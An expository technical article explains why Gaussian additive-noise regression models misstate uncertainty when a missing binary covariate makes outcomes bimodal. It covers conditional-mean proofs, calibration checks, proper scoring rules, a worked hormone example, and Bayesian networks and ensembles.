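# Additive-noise regression and multi-modal outcomes: when a model's stated uncertainty can be trusted

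## What an additive-noise regression model says about uncertainty

Regression predicts a number, called the outcome, from other recorded quantities, called covariates or inputs. For example, it can predict the price of a house from its floor area and district. Since the covariates rarely determine the outcome completely, most regression models have two parts, a central value for each set of inputs and an allowance for scatter around it. In an additive-noise model, the scatter is a random term added to the central value. The modeller fixes the shape of the term's distribution in advance, usually as a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve with a single peak.

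Additive-noise regression works well when outcomes cluster around one value. It goes wrong when the same input can lead to two or more separate clusters of outcomes. Each peak in a distribution is called a mode, so a distribution with two peaks is bimodal and one with several is multi-modal. The cause is often a missing covariate, a variable that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. The simplest case is a yes/no variable that moves the outcome up or down. The model still outputs a central value and an error bar, but neither need correspond to outcomes that actually occur.

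### Fixed and input-dependent noise

Write x for the input and y for the outcome. The model is

y = f(x) + e, with e ~ N(0, σ²).

Here f is the function that training fits, such as a straight line or a large neural network, and e is normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With fixed (homoscedastic) noise, σ is the same for all inputs. With input-dependent (heteroscedastic) noise, the model predicts σ(x) for each input, so the error bar can be wider for some inputs than for others.

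Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, write out the training objective for each version. For fixed noise, each data point contributes (y − f(x))² / 2σ² plus a constant, which is ordinary squared error up to scale. Anyone who trains a network on squared error and reads the result as a probability forecast has therefore adopted the fixed-noise model, knowingly or not. The value of σ makes no difference to the best f, and modellers often pick it arbitrarily. For input-dependent noise, the contribution is

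log σ(x) + (y − f(x))² / 2σ(x)², plus a constant.

A large σ(x) shrinks the second term where f misses badly, but it increases the first term. The network can therefore indicate low confidence about ambiguous cases by predicting a high variance, as *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes.

Gaussian process regression puts a probability distribution over the function f itself, but its standard form still predicts a single normal distribution for each input. In *GGMPs*, Tekriwal, Risser and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this limit.

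### Why squared loss leads to the average

Let m(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases that share the input x. Among all possible functions, m has the smallest expected squared error. Chen (2026), in *The conditional-mean barrier*, gives a proof that takes a few lines. Write Y = m(X) + W, where W is whatever remains after subtracting the mean. By construction W averages zero at every input. For any candidate f,

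E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(m(X) − f(X))²] + 2E[(m(X) − f(X))W] + E[W²].

At a fixed input, m(X) − f(X) is just a number and W averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the average variance of the outcome around its conditional mean. What remains is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(m(X) − f(X))²] + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first part is a reducible gap, which is zero when f equals m. The second part does not contain f, so adding capacity to the network cannot change it.

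The proof assumes nothing about normality, linearity or additive noise (only that the variance is finite), and this generality makes it easy to read too much into the result. The conditional mean is the best single number under squared loss. It does not follow that the mean is a likely outcome, or even a possible one. Chen's example is a two-branch law: at each input x, the outcome equals a(x) with probability one half and b(x) with probability one half. Then

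m(x) = (a(x) + b(x)) / 2 and Var(Y | X = x) = (a(x) − b(x))² / 4.

Wherever the branches differ, the optimal prediction is their midpoint, which never occurs. The standard deviation is half the distance between the branches, so a normal distribution with this mean and variance puts about 68% of its probability strictly between a(x) and b(x), where no outcomes occur.

The usual summary of fit, the coefficient of determination, does not reveal this. It is defined as R² = 1 − E[(Y − f(X))²] / Var(Y) and measures the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. By the decomposition above, its maximum is Var(m(X)) / Var(Y), which is below one whenever the input does not fully determine the outcome. If the maximum is 0.7, a model that reaches it cannot be improved by a better f, which Chen calls "the single most under-appreciated point in applied regression". But the remaining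 0.3 could come from one broad bell curve or from two narrow branches, and R² does not distinguish between them.

Chen shows that a network trained with squared loss still predicts the conditional mean when it is given random numbers as an extra input, rather than sometimes predicting one branch and sometimes the other. The variance these numbers cause in the network's output adds to the expected loss, so training drives that variance to zero.

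### What a fitted normal distribution can match

Getting beyond the mean requires a loss that judges a whole distribution. The standard one is log loss. If the model assigns density q(y | x) to the outcome that occurred,

log loss = −log q(y | x),

so the model pays heavily for outcomes it treated as nearly impossible. The two training objectives for normal noise given earlier are both log losses.

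What log loss aims at becomes clear with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a model distribution q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) dy.

The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the average extra log loss from forecasting q when outcomes follow p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The expected log loss at an input equals KL(p ‖ q) plus the entropy of p, −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy, which does not depend on the model. Minimising log loss therefore means finding the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from p among those the model can express.

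Now let the model output any normal distribution it likes, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, at an input where the true outcomes have mean m and variance V. Averaging the log loss over the true outcomes gives

log σ + (V + (m − μ)²) / 2σ², plus a constant.

Choosing μ = m removes the squared term. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero then gives 1/σ = V/σ³, so σ² = V. The best normal distribution therefore has the true mean and variance. Cervera and colleagues prove the same result for several outcomes at once, with a covariance matrix in place of V.

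That formula depends on the true distribution only through m and V. If one process produces a single bell and another produces two spikes with the same mean and variance, the fitted model is the same for both, no matter how much data is collected. Input-dependent noise lets the bell's width vary between inputs, but the model still predicts a single peak at each input.

A variance that depends on the input is still useful. Cervera and colleagues point out that a fixed-noise model with a badly chosen σ can predict a value in the empty region between the modes with low variance, while an input-dependent model at least predicts high variance there. Even that high variance is misleading, since the outcome may be very predictable once one knows which branch applies.

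Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting θ of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution (p is not in the set {q_θ}). In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) show that, under standard regularity conditions, the log-loss fit converges to the parameters with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth as data accumulate, even if that divergence is not zero. The estimates look stable and the training curve looks normal despite the misspecification. A larger network does not help, because the restriction is in the output distribution. Models such as mixture density networks relax this restriction by outputting several bell curves.

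### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part, due to ignorance about the best model, and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. For regression, Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty at x more precisely as Var(Y | x), the spread in Y that remains however much data one collects on the same input variables, and epistemic uncertainty as all other uncertainty in a prediction.

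"Irreducible" here is relative to the list of inputs. Suppose Z is a missing covariate. The law of total variance, as Gruber and colleagues apply it, gives

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²],

where both outer averages run over the values of Z that occur at x. The first term is the scatter that would remain if Z were known. The second is the scatter that exists only because Z is missing. If Z alone decides between the branches a(x) and b(x), the first term is zero and the whole of the "irreducible" variance is the absence of one variable. More rows in the data table leave it untouched, while one more column would remove it. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same practical point about measuring additional features.

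Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual ways of identifying epistemic uncertainty are inconsistent. In Young's construction, every training case has input 0 and a coin-flip label, while a hidden bit decides the label at input 1. More training data carry no information about the hidden bit, but a single observation at input 1 reveals it. The standard information-theoretic measure classes all of the uncertainty at input 1 as epistemic, but the standard definition, "vanishes with more training data", excludes it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data one can collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the distinct quantities researchers use them for. The terms remain useful as shorthand if one states which inputs and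 which data are available.

There is a more practical trap in how software estimates the two parts. The usual method fits many versions of a model, with parameters θ drawn from a Bayesian posterior or taken from an ensemble of separately trained networks, and splits the variance of the pooled prediction ŷ:

Var(ŷ | x) = E_θ[Var(ŷ | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[ŷ | x, θ]).

The first term is the aleatoric estimate, and the second, the versions' disagreement about the mean, is the epistemic estimate. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, object that an error shared by all the versions does not appear in the second term. For example, ten networks that output normal distributions can agree closely on the midpoint between two branches. Their epistemic estimate is then close to zero, although all ten distributions have the wrong shape.

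### Coverage, calibration and the PIT

Several checks compare a model's stated distribution with what happened. The simplest is coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. With intervals from l(x) to u(x) and n test cases,

coverage = (number of cases with l(xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ u(xᵢ)) / n.

A 90% interval should contain about 90% of outcomes, but coverage doesn't measure where inside the interval those outcomes fall. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) illustrates the problem with bimodal data, where a symmetric interval around the mean includes a region with no samples. Gruber and colleagues note that when a covariate Z is missing, the same intervals can also be too wide for some values of Z and too narrow for others.

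Calibration is the broader requirement that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Let F(y | x) be the model's cumulative distribution function, its probability for a value at or below y. Calibration in the common sense means that

P(F(Y | X) ≤ α) = α for every α between 0 and 1,

so that, for example, a tenth of all outcomes fall below the model's 10% points. The quantity inside the bracket, u = F(y | x), is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For a calibrated model with a continuous distribution, the PIT values over many cases are uniform, and their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means that the intervals are too narrow, as *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) explains.

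A flat histogram does guarantee correct coverage for every interval between two of the model's quantiles. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, nevertheless place it among the checks that are easy to run but weak, because it pools all cases and errors at different inputs can cancel. At the top of their hierarchy stands auto-calibration:

P(Y in B | F) = F(B) for every set of outcomes B.

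In words, auto-calibration means that across all the cases where the model issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. A single bell curve issued for two-branch data fails this test. Resin and colleagues judge auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression. It is also not enough by itself, since a model that ignores x and always issues the overall distribution of outcomes satisfies it. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning distributions as concentrated as calibration allows.

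### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule S(P, y) combines these demands by giving a penalty to a forecast distribution P once the outcome y is known. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes really follow Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the rule proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Under a proper rule a forecaster who believes Q cannot expect to gain by announcing something else. Under a strictly proper one, any other announcement has an expected cost. The property carries over to regression: averaged over inputs, a strictly proper score reaches its minimum only at the true conditional distribution.

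Log loss is strictly proper. So is the continuous ranked probability score, for distributions with a finite mean:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. It measures the distance between the predicted distribution and a step at the observed value, in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it reduces to the absolute error. Squared error of the mean is proper but not strictly proper. Every distribution with the right mean gets the same score, so the rule cannot distinguish two branches from one bell.

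Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution has the best expected score, but strict propriety does not determine the margin. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. For two equally likely branches a distance 2h apart, the true forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.5h, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance scores about 0.6h, only a fifth worse. Under log loss, if each branch is a narrow bell curve, the normal forecast's disadvantage grows without limit as the curves get narrower.

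In practice, researchers often use neither score. Landsgesell and colleagues find that TabArena and TALENT, two widely used benchmarks for prediction from tabular data, still assess regression mainly by root-mean-square error and R², even for models that output a full distribution.

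## A missing yes/no variable: a worked example

Suppose a medical dataset lists each person's weight, height, blood pressure and age but not their sex, and the task is to predict the level of testosterone or oestrogen in their blood. Han, Zheng and Zhou (2022) use this case in *CARD* to motivate a model that learns the whole conditional distribution. They expect the hormone level to be bimodal, with a conditional mean that may not be close to any value the person could have.

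Testosterone concentrations in men and women form two clearly separate groups. *Circulating Testosterone as the Hormonal Basis of Sex Differences in Athletic Performance* (Handelsman, Hirschberg and Bermon, 2018) pools studies that used mass spectrometry and gives 95% ranges of 7.7 to 29.4 nmol/L for healthy men aged 18 to 40 and 0 to 1.7 nmol/L for healthy menstruating women under 40. For a rough calculation, we can assume that each group's mean is the middle of its range and its standard deviation is a quarter of the range's width. An equal mix of the two groups then has a mean and a standard deviation of about 9.7 nmol/L each. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a 95% interval of about −9 to 29 nmol/L and puts about 16% of its probability on negative concentrations.

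The real groups have very different spreads, which complicates the arithmetic, so the numbers from here on are invented. Levels are normally distributed with a mean of 12 in group A and 20 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The recorded covariates carry no information about which group a person belongs to.

### What the error bar gets wrong

If the two groups are equally common, the conditional mean is 16, and the variance is the variance within each group plus the variance between their centres, 1 + 4² = 17. The best-fitting normal distribution therefore has mean 16 and standard deviation 4.12, and its 95% interval runs from about 7.9 to 24.1. This distribution puts 19% of its probability within 1 unit of the mean, but the true share is 0.13%.

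Coverage gives a confusing picture of this error, because the result depends on which interval one checks:

| Stated coverage | Interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2 to 18.8 | 11% |
| 74% | 11.4 to 20.6 | 74% |
| 80% | 10.7 to 21.3 | 90% |
| 95% | 7.9 to 24.1 | almost 100% |

The model's narrow intervals lie mostly in the gap between the two groups and contain almost no one, while its wide intervals extend past both groups. The 74% interval does contain about 74% of outcomes, so the model passes a coverage check at that level. Han and colleagues describe a similar coincidence, in which a stated 95% interval runs from the 1st to the 96th percentile of the true distribution, so its coverage is correct even though the predicted distribution is wrong. For the hormone data, the shortest region that holds 95% of outcomes is two separate ranges, 10 to 14 and 18 to 22, which together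 are about half as long as the model's 95% interval.

The normal forecast's log loss is 0.72 nats per person higher than the true distribution's (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A forecaster who knew each person's group would do better than the normal forecast by ½ log 17 = 1.42 nats. Of that gap, log 2 = 0.69 nats comes from not knowing the group, which would affect even a perfect forecaster, and the rest comes from the normal forecast's wrong shape. The normal forecast gives a typical outcome about half the density that the true distribution does.

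If group A instead makes up 90% of people and group B 10%, the mean moves to 12.8 and the standard deviation falls to 2.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 7.7 to 17.9. It contains practically everyone in group A and about 2% of group B. Overall coverage is 90%, which looks like mild overconfidence, but nearly all of the misses are in group B. Conformal prediction, a way of adjusting intervals until their overall coverage is right, can raise overall coverage to 95%, but it doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for group B.

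A fixed-noise model has a further problem when only some inputs are ambiguous. Handelsman and colleagues report that testosterone levels are the same in boys and girls before puberty, so a missing sex variable matters for adults but hardly at all for children. Suppose half the people in the invented dataset are children, with levels centred on 12 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are adults from the two equal groups. The model can learn the right mean for each age, 12 for children and 16 for adults. But it has only one σ, and fitting sets σ² to the average squared error, (1 + 17) / 2 = 9, so everyone gets the same error bar of 3.

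The children's interval, 6.1 to 17.9, is three times too wide; 10 to 14 would be enough. The adults' interval, 10.1 to 21.9, is narrower than their true standard deviation would justify and is centred on the gap. Input-dependent noise corrects the standard deviations to 1 for children and 4.12 for adults, but the adults' predicted distribution still peaks at 16, in the gap.

### When two groups make two peaks

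A missing yes/no variable does not always produce two peaks. If the two groups are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, their mixture is bimodal if and only if their means are more than 2σ apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof and traces the result to Helguerro in 1904.

The proof uses the fact that a normal density curves downward within one standard deviation, σ, of its centre and upward farther out. The midpoint of the mixture is half the separation from each centre. If the separation exceeds 2σ, both densities curve upward at the midpoint, so their sum has a local minimum there, with a peak on either side. If the separation is smaller, both curve downward and the midpoint is the only peak.

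Groups of unequal size must be further apart to produce two peaks, because the larger group's slope can hide the smaller group's peak. In Schilling and colleagues' table, a 40/60 split with equal spreads requires a separation of about 2.4σ, and a 30/70 split about 2.7σ. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* gives the general condition for equal spreads, which is that the separation must exceed 2σ and the mixing share must lie within a certain range. The hormone groups are 8σ apart, and in the equal mix the density at 16 is less than a thousandth of the density at the peaks.

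Adult height does not have two peaks, although it is the usual classroom example of bimodality. In the American survey data that Schilling and colleagues use, young men average 69.3 inches and young women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The means differ by 5.2 inches, but they would have to differ by about 6.1 to produce two peaks. Even so, sex accounts for about 46% of the variance in height in an equal mix of men and women. A missing variable can therefore be very informative while a single bell curve still describes the outcomes well. In that case, the error bar's width and shape are both accurate for someone who does not know the person's sex.

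### Recording the variable

Adding a column for group to the hormone data removes the second peak. The model then predicts 12 or 20, depending on the group, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the simple additive-noise form is exactly right. The variance falls from 17 to 1, so 16 of the 17 units that looked like aleatoric uncertainty came from the missing column.

Researchers who have the yes/no variable use it in their analysis. In *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021) searched for genetic influences on testosterone in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ran separate analyses for 142,778 women and 146,339 men. For two other blood measurements, they analysed both sexes together with sex as a covariate.

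According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, adding inputs generally raises epistemic uncertainty because a larger model needs more data. This need not happen if the new variable is important enough. With 100 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the pooled mean is 0.41. After the split, each group's mean is based on only 50 people, but its standard error is 0.14 because the scatter within a group is so much smaller.

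Better records can remove only some of the randomness in outcomes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's exact motion. It distinguishes this from randomness that belongs to the underlying theory, as in quantum mechanics, where no extra column would help.

In their second example, Han and colleagues write that a person's chance of developing breast cancer is also likely to be bimodal when sex is unrecorded. The chance may well be bimodal across people, but the outcome in the data is yes or no, and a mixture of two chances of a yes/no outcome is a single chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 12% for women and 0.1% for men. For a person equally likely to be either, the chance is 6.05%. That number fully specifies the conditional distribution, so a model that outputs it has the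 right shape. Of a thousand such people, about 60 will develop the disease, as forecast.

The forecast lacks sharpness. Recording sex would make it sharper, though not in the way the hormone example suggests. The variance of a yes/no outcome with chance p is p(1 − p), which is 0.057 for the mixed forecast, 0.106 for women and 0.001 for men. Learning that the person is a woman therefore makes the outcome less certain, even though the average variance over both sexes falls slightly, to 0.053. *JUCAL* gives the example of a sale that looks almost impossible until one learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the chance closer to one half. More covariates reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but can raise it for particular cases.

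### Telling a poor fit from a missing variable

In practice, nobody knows in advance that a variable is missing. The modeller sees only that the errors are large, which could also mean that f fits badly. Chen offers two diagnostics to distinguish these causes.

One is residual orthogonality. The residual is the part of the outcome left over after prediction, Y − f(X). The function f equals the conditional mean m exactly when

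E[(Y − f(X)) ψ(X)] = 0 for every function ψ of the inputs with finite variance.

If f = m, the residual averages zero at each input, so its product with any function of the input also averages zero. Conversely, choosing ψ = m − f turns the left side into E[(m(X) − f(X))²], which is zero only if f = m.

To apply the test, one picks a list of probe functions ψ that the model was not built from, such as polynomials of higher degree, and computes the residuals rᵢ on data held out from training. (Training already forces the residuals to be uncorrelated with the model's own features, so checking those is uninformative.) With each probe scaled to mean zero and variance one, the effect size is

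e(ψ) = (average of rᵢψ(xᵢ))² / (average of rᵢ²).

This is the share of the residual variance that a correction along ψ would remove. Chen prefers it to a significance test as the stopping rule, because with enough data even a negligible trend becomes statistically significant.

The other diagnostic is the explained-variance ceiling, the highest R² that any function of the recorded inputs can reach. The ceiling is usually unknown, but once the probes detect no more correctable error, the remaining mean squared error estimates the irreducible variance.

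Chen tests both on a two-branch law with a known answer, sin(2πx) ± (0.5 + 0.3 cos(2πx)), for which the highest achievable R² is 0.629. A quadratic fitted to 800 points leaves an obvious trend, and one probe alone would remove about 43% of its residual variance. A polynomial of degree 9 reaches an R² of 0.620, and no probe would remove more than about 0.1%. Only the quadratic needs a better f. If the degree-9 model's error is still too large for the task, the options are more informative inputs or a loss that scores distributions. If the error is tolerable, Chen advises stopping there.

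The second verdict rests on finding no faults, so a poor model can pass if the probes miss them. Chen therefore recommends adding probes until the result is stable.

In the invented dataset of children and adults, a model that predicts 12 for the children and 16 for the adults passes the orthogonality test. Its R² equals the ceiling of 4/13, or 0.31. Recording sex raises the ceiling to 12/13, or 0.92. Neither the test nor R² distinguishes the adults' two groups from a single broad bell curve. A histogram of the adults' residuals would show the two groups as lumps at −4 and +4. The histogram is less reliable when the distance between branches changes with the input, because pooling the residuals then blurs the lumps.

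### Why adding random numbers does not help

A natural remedy is to give the model a source of randomness, so that it sometimes answers 12 and sometimes 20. But training on squared loss removes the randomness again, which Chen proves by splitting the loss into three terms. Let g(X, ξ) be the prediction, where ξ is a random input independent of everything else, and let ḡ(X) be its average over ξ. Then

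E[(Y − g(X, ξ))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(m(X) − ḡ(X))²] + E[Var(g(X, ξ) | X)].

This follows from writing the error as the sum of Y − m, m − ḡ and ḡ − g. At a fixed input, the first piece averages to zero over outcomes, the second is constant, and the third averages to zero over ξ, so the cross terms vanish when the error is squared and averaged. Training cannot change the first term on the right. The other two are never negative, so the best model makes both zero, which means that ḡ = m and g does not vary with ξ.

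In the equal-groups example, always answering 16 gives an expected squared error of 17. Drawing answers from the exact true distribution would give 34, because the variance of the model's answers is added to the variance of the outcome. In Chen's two-branch test, the average variance of a model's outputs fell from 0.64 to 0.0000001 over training.

CRPS ranks the same two models in the opposite order. For a set of random predictions, it equals the average distance from the predictions to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of predictions. The subtraction offsets the penalty for spread. Always answering 16 scores 4.0, while the true distribution gets a better (lower) score of about 2.3.

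Weather forecasting shows the same contrast on a larger scale. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes machine-learning models at ECMWF, the European weather centre. The version trained on squared error loses small-scale detail as it forecasts further ahead, because a blurred field has a lower squared error than a sharp feature in the wrong place. Forecasters had earlier combined several squared-error models into ensembles, but these tend to have too little spread. Lang and colleagues instead inject random noise into the network and train it on a variant of CRPS. The resulting forecasts keep realistic variability over the ten days shown, with no visible blurring.

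### Missing variables in a model of the atmosphere

The missing covariate need not be a column that somebody forgot. In simulations it is often everything too small or too fast to compute. The two-scale Lorenz-96 system is a standard toy model of this situation, a ring of slow variables Xₖ that represent the atmosphere around a circle of latitude, each coupled to several fast variables. The slow variables obey

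dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂)Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + F + Cₖ,

where F is a constant and Cₖ is the combined push from the fast variables attached to Xₖ. A cheap simulation leaves out the fast variables and has to estimate Cₖ from the slow ones. Many full states share the same slow values, as Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, point out, so even a perfect simulation of the slow variables would have a distribution of possible next steps.

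Chen fits polynomials that predict Cₖ from Xₖ and its two neighbours. The largest effect size among the probes falls from 0.193 at degree 1 to 0.0034 at degree 3, below the chosen tolerance of 0.01. The degree-3 fit leaves about 26% of the variance in the push unexplained, and Chen takes this as irreducible from those three inputs. The figure is approximate, since the R² of 0.684 on a separate test set would put it nearer 32%.

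Chen then runs the slow system on its own, with the fitted mean in place of the fast variables. The variance of each Xₖ matches the full system almost exactly, so the slow system would pass a routine check. But the energy of the whole ring (half the average of Xₖ²) has only 4.6% of the correct variance. Adding normal noise with an input-dependent spread, fitted by log loss, raises this to 53%.

This is good evidence that a conditional mean can be accurate at each step and still produce the wrong behaviour when a simulation uses it repeatedly. The example doesn't test multiple peaks, because the residuals are close to normally distributed. After Chen rescales them by their predicted spread, 71% lie within one standard deviation and 94% within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution. Separate peaks may be absent because each push is a sum of eight fast variables. Part of the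 remaining shortfall may arise because Chen draws new noise independently at every step, while the real fast variables change continuously. Ephrati and Woodfield cite earlier work on the same system in which noise correlated over time gave reliable forecasts.

### When the mean and variance are enough

A good defence of the additive-noise model is that many decisions do not depend on the shape of the distribution. If the loss is the squared distance between the chosen value and the outcome, the conditional mean is the best choice whether the outcomes form one bell or two spikes, and the variance is the expected loss of that choice.

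The same holds for sequences of decisions when costs are quadratic and the system responds linearly. The best decision under uncertainty is then the one that would be best if every random quantity took its mean value. Economists and control engineers call this certainty equivalence, which *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) credits to Simon in 1956 and Theil in 1957. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains that the random disturbance enters the future cost through a linear term, whose average depends only on the disturbance's mean, and a quadratic term that the decision cannot affect.

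The defence depends on the loss being quadratic. Suppose a hormone treatment works only if the dose is within 2 units of the person's level. A dose of 16, the mean level, works for about 2% of people, while a dose of 12 works for 48%.

Overestimates and underestimates can also have different consequences, and *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) calls quadratic loss inappropriate when they do. If each unit of underestimation adds a loss of 3 and each unit of overestimation adds a loss of 1, the best choice is the 75% point of the distribution. For the equal groups that is 20, with an expected loss of 4.8. The fitted normal distribution puts the 75% point at 18.8, which gives an expected loss of 5.3, while using the mean gives 8.0. The normal distribution therefore achieves most of the possible reduction in loss, even though it has the wrong shape.

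The model is also safe to use for totals over many independent cases. The means and variances add, and by the central limit theorem the total approaches a normal distribution whatever the shape of the individual distributions. For 100 people drawn independently from the equal groups, the total level has mean 1,600 and standard deviation 41, so the model's 95% interval of about 1,519 to 1,681 is accurate. But the cases must be independent. If all 100 samples come from a clinic that treats only one of the groups, and nobody recorded which, the total will be close to 1,200 or 2,000, well outside that interval.

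## Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes and ensembles on data with two branches

Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes and ensembles all keep many candidate functions instead of one, and their error bars widen where the candidates disagree. In the standard versions, this disagreement does not reveal a wrong output distribution, because every candidate has the same normal noise and, with enough data, all of them end up near the same midpoint between the branches.

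### Where the posterior settles

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters θ. The likelihood is the density that the model gives to the training data for a particular θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, and the prediction for a new input averages over it:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

An average of many bell curves can have several peaks, so a normal likelihood does not by itself rule out a two-peaked prediction. But the posterior would have to keep weight on functions near each branch, and McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, give a short derivation of why it generally does not. With n observations, the posterior is the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

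E_Q[average log loss of θ on the data] + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n.

The second term becomes negligible as n grows. The first averages the losses of individual parameter values, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the value with the lowest loss. The posterior therefore concentrates on the θ whose distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is also the target of an ordinary log-loss fit. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) traces this result to Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). More data gradually removes the influence of a bad prior but generally does not correct a wrong likelihood.

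The invented hormone data, with equal groups centred on 12 and 20, show how strongly Bayes' rule favours a mean between the two groups. Suppose the model allows any mean θ but fixes its standard deviation at 1, the spread within each group. The expected log loss is 9.4 nats at θ = 16 and 17.4 nats at either 12 or 20, where half the people belong to a group centred 8 units away. A posterior split evenly between 12 and 20 has an average loss of 17.4, so Bayes' rule moves all the weight to 16. Yet the split posterior's averaged prediction is exactly the true distribution, with a log loss of only 2.1.

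The posterior is also too narrow in this example. For 100 people, its standard deviation is 0.1, but the true standard deviation of the sample mean is 0.41. A 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the posterior) therefore contains the true mean in only about 37% of samples. Jewson describes a common repair, raising the likelihood to a power w below one to widen the posterior. Here w = 1/17 gives the correct width for θ. The prediction is still one bell curve centred near 16, because the repair changes the uncertainty about θ but not the assumed shape of the noise.

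If the model also learns its standard deviation, it again learns a value of 4.12. The epistemic uncertainty about the mean is then 0.41 with 100 people and 0.04 with 10,000. The extra data reduce this uncertainty tenfold, but the predicted distribution still peaks where there are almost no people.

### Bayesian neural networks

Cervera and colleagues tested this on neural networks in 2021. In their one-dimensional problem, the outcome is x³ + 50 or x³ − 50 with equal probability, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 3, for inputs between −4 and 4. They trained a Bayesian neural network with fixed normal noise on 1,000 points. It learned the correct mean, and its epistemic uncertainty vanished throughout the training range.

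They also measured log loss after training on 50 points, with and without a Bayesian treatment of the weights. One of their output distributions was a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a more complex one through a series of invertible functions.

| Output distribution | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed noise | 144.5 | 144.9 |
| Normal, input-dependent noise | 5.40 | 5.41 |
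| Normalizing flow | 3.82 | 3.75 |

The choice of output distribution makes a large difference, while the Bayesian treatment makes almost none. However, the score of 144 exaggerates the effect of the distribution's shape because it comes from fixing σ at 3, the noise within a single branch. With the true total variance of 2,509, the same predictions would score about 5.3. That is roughly the best score any normal distribution can reach here, so better weights could have improved the input-dependent network's score of 5.40 only slightly. A perfect forecast would score about 3.2.

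Among the three ordinary networks, the two more flexible ones did worse when the data had only one branch. Trained on 20 points from x³ plus normal noise, the fixed-noise network had a log loss of 2.70, compared with 3.36 for the network with input-dependent noise and 3.43 for the flow.

Cervera and colleagues explain the false confidence by dividing epistemic uncertainty into two parts: uncertainty about which member of the model class is closest to the truth (approximation uncertainty) and uncertainty about whether the class contains the truth (model uncertainty). A distribution over weights covers only approximation uncertainty, but people often report it as if it covered all epistemic uncertainty.

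Approximate inference is not the main reason these Bayesian networks miss the two branches. Cervera and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution, in this case one that treats all the weights as independent and normal. In *Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles* (2026), Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues instead trained a network with 50 hidden units by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior. Their data have two branches for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and one elsewhere. With a normal likelihood and a single learned variance, the network still missed the two-branch region and averaged across it.

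Approximation can further limit a network's ability to predict several peaks. Each hidden unit adds up many weighted inputs. If the weights are independent, the central limit theorem makes this sum approach a normal distribution as the network gets wider. Winheim and colleagues point out that some training methods go further and replace each intermediate value with a normal distribution, so the prediction cannot have several peaks, whatever the data look like.

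### Ensembles and what their agreement means

The networks in an ensemble differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in their training samples. If each one minimises squared loss, their predictions all approach the conditional mean and so become similar. In the hormone example, their agreement would be good evidence that the mean is close to 16, but it would not indicate whether anyone has a level of 16.

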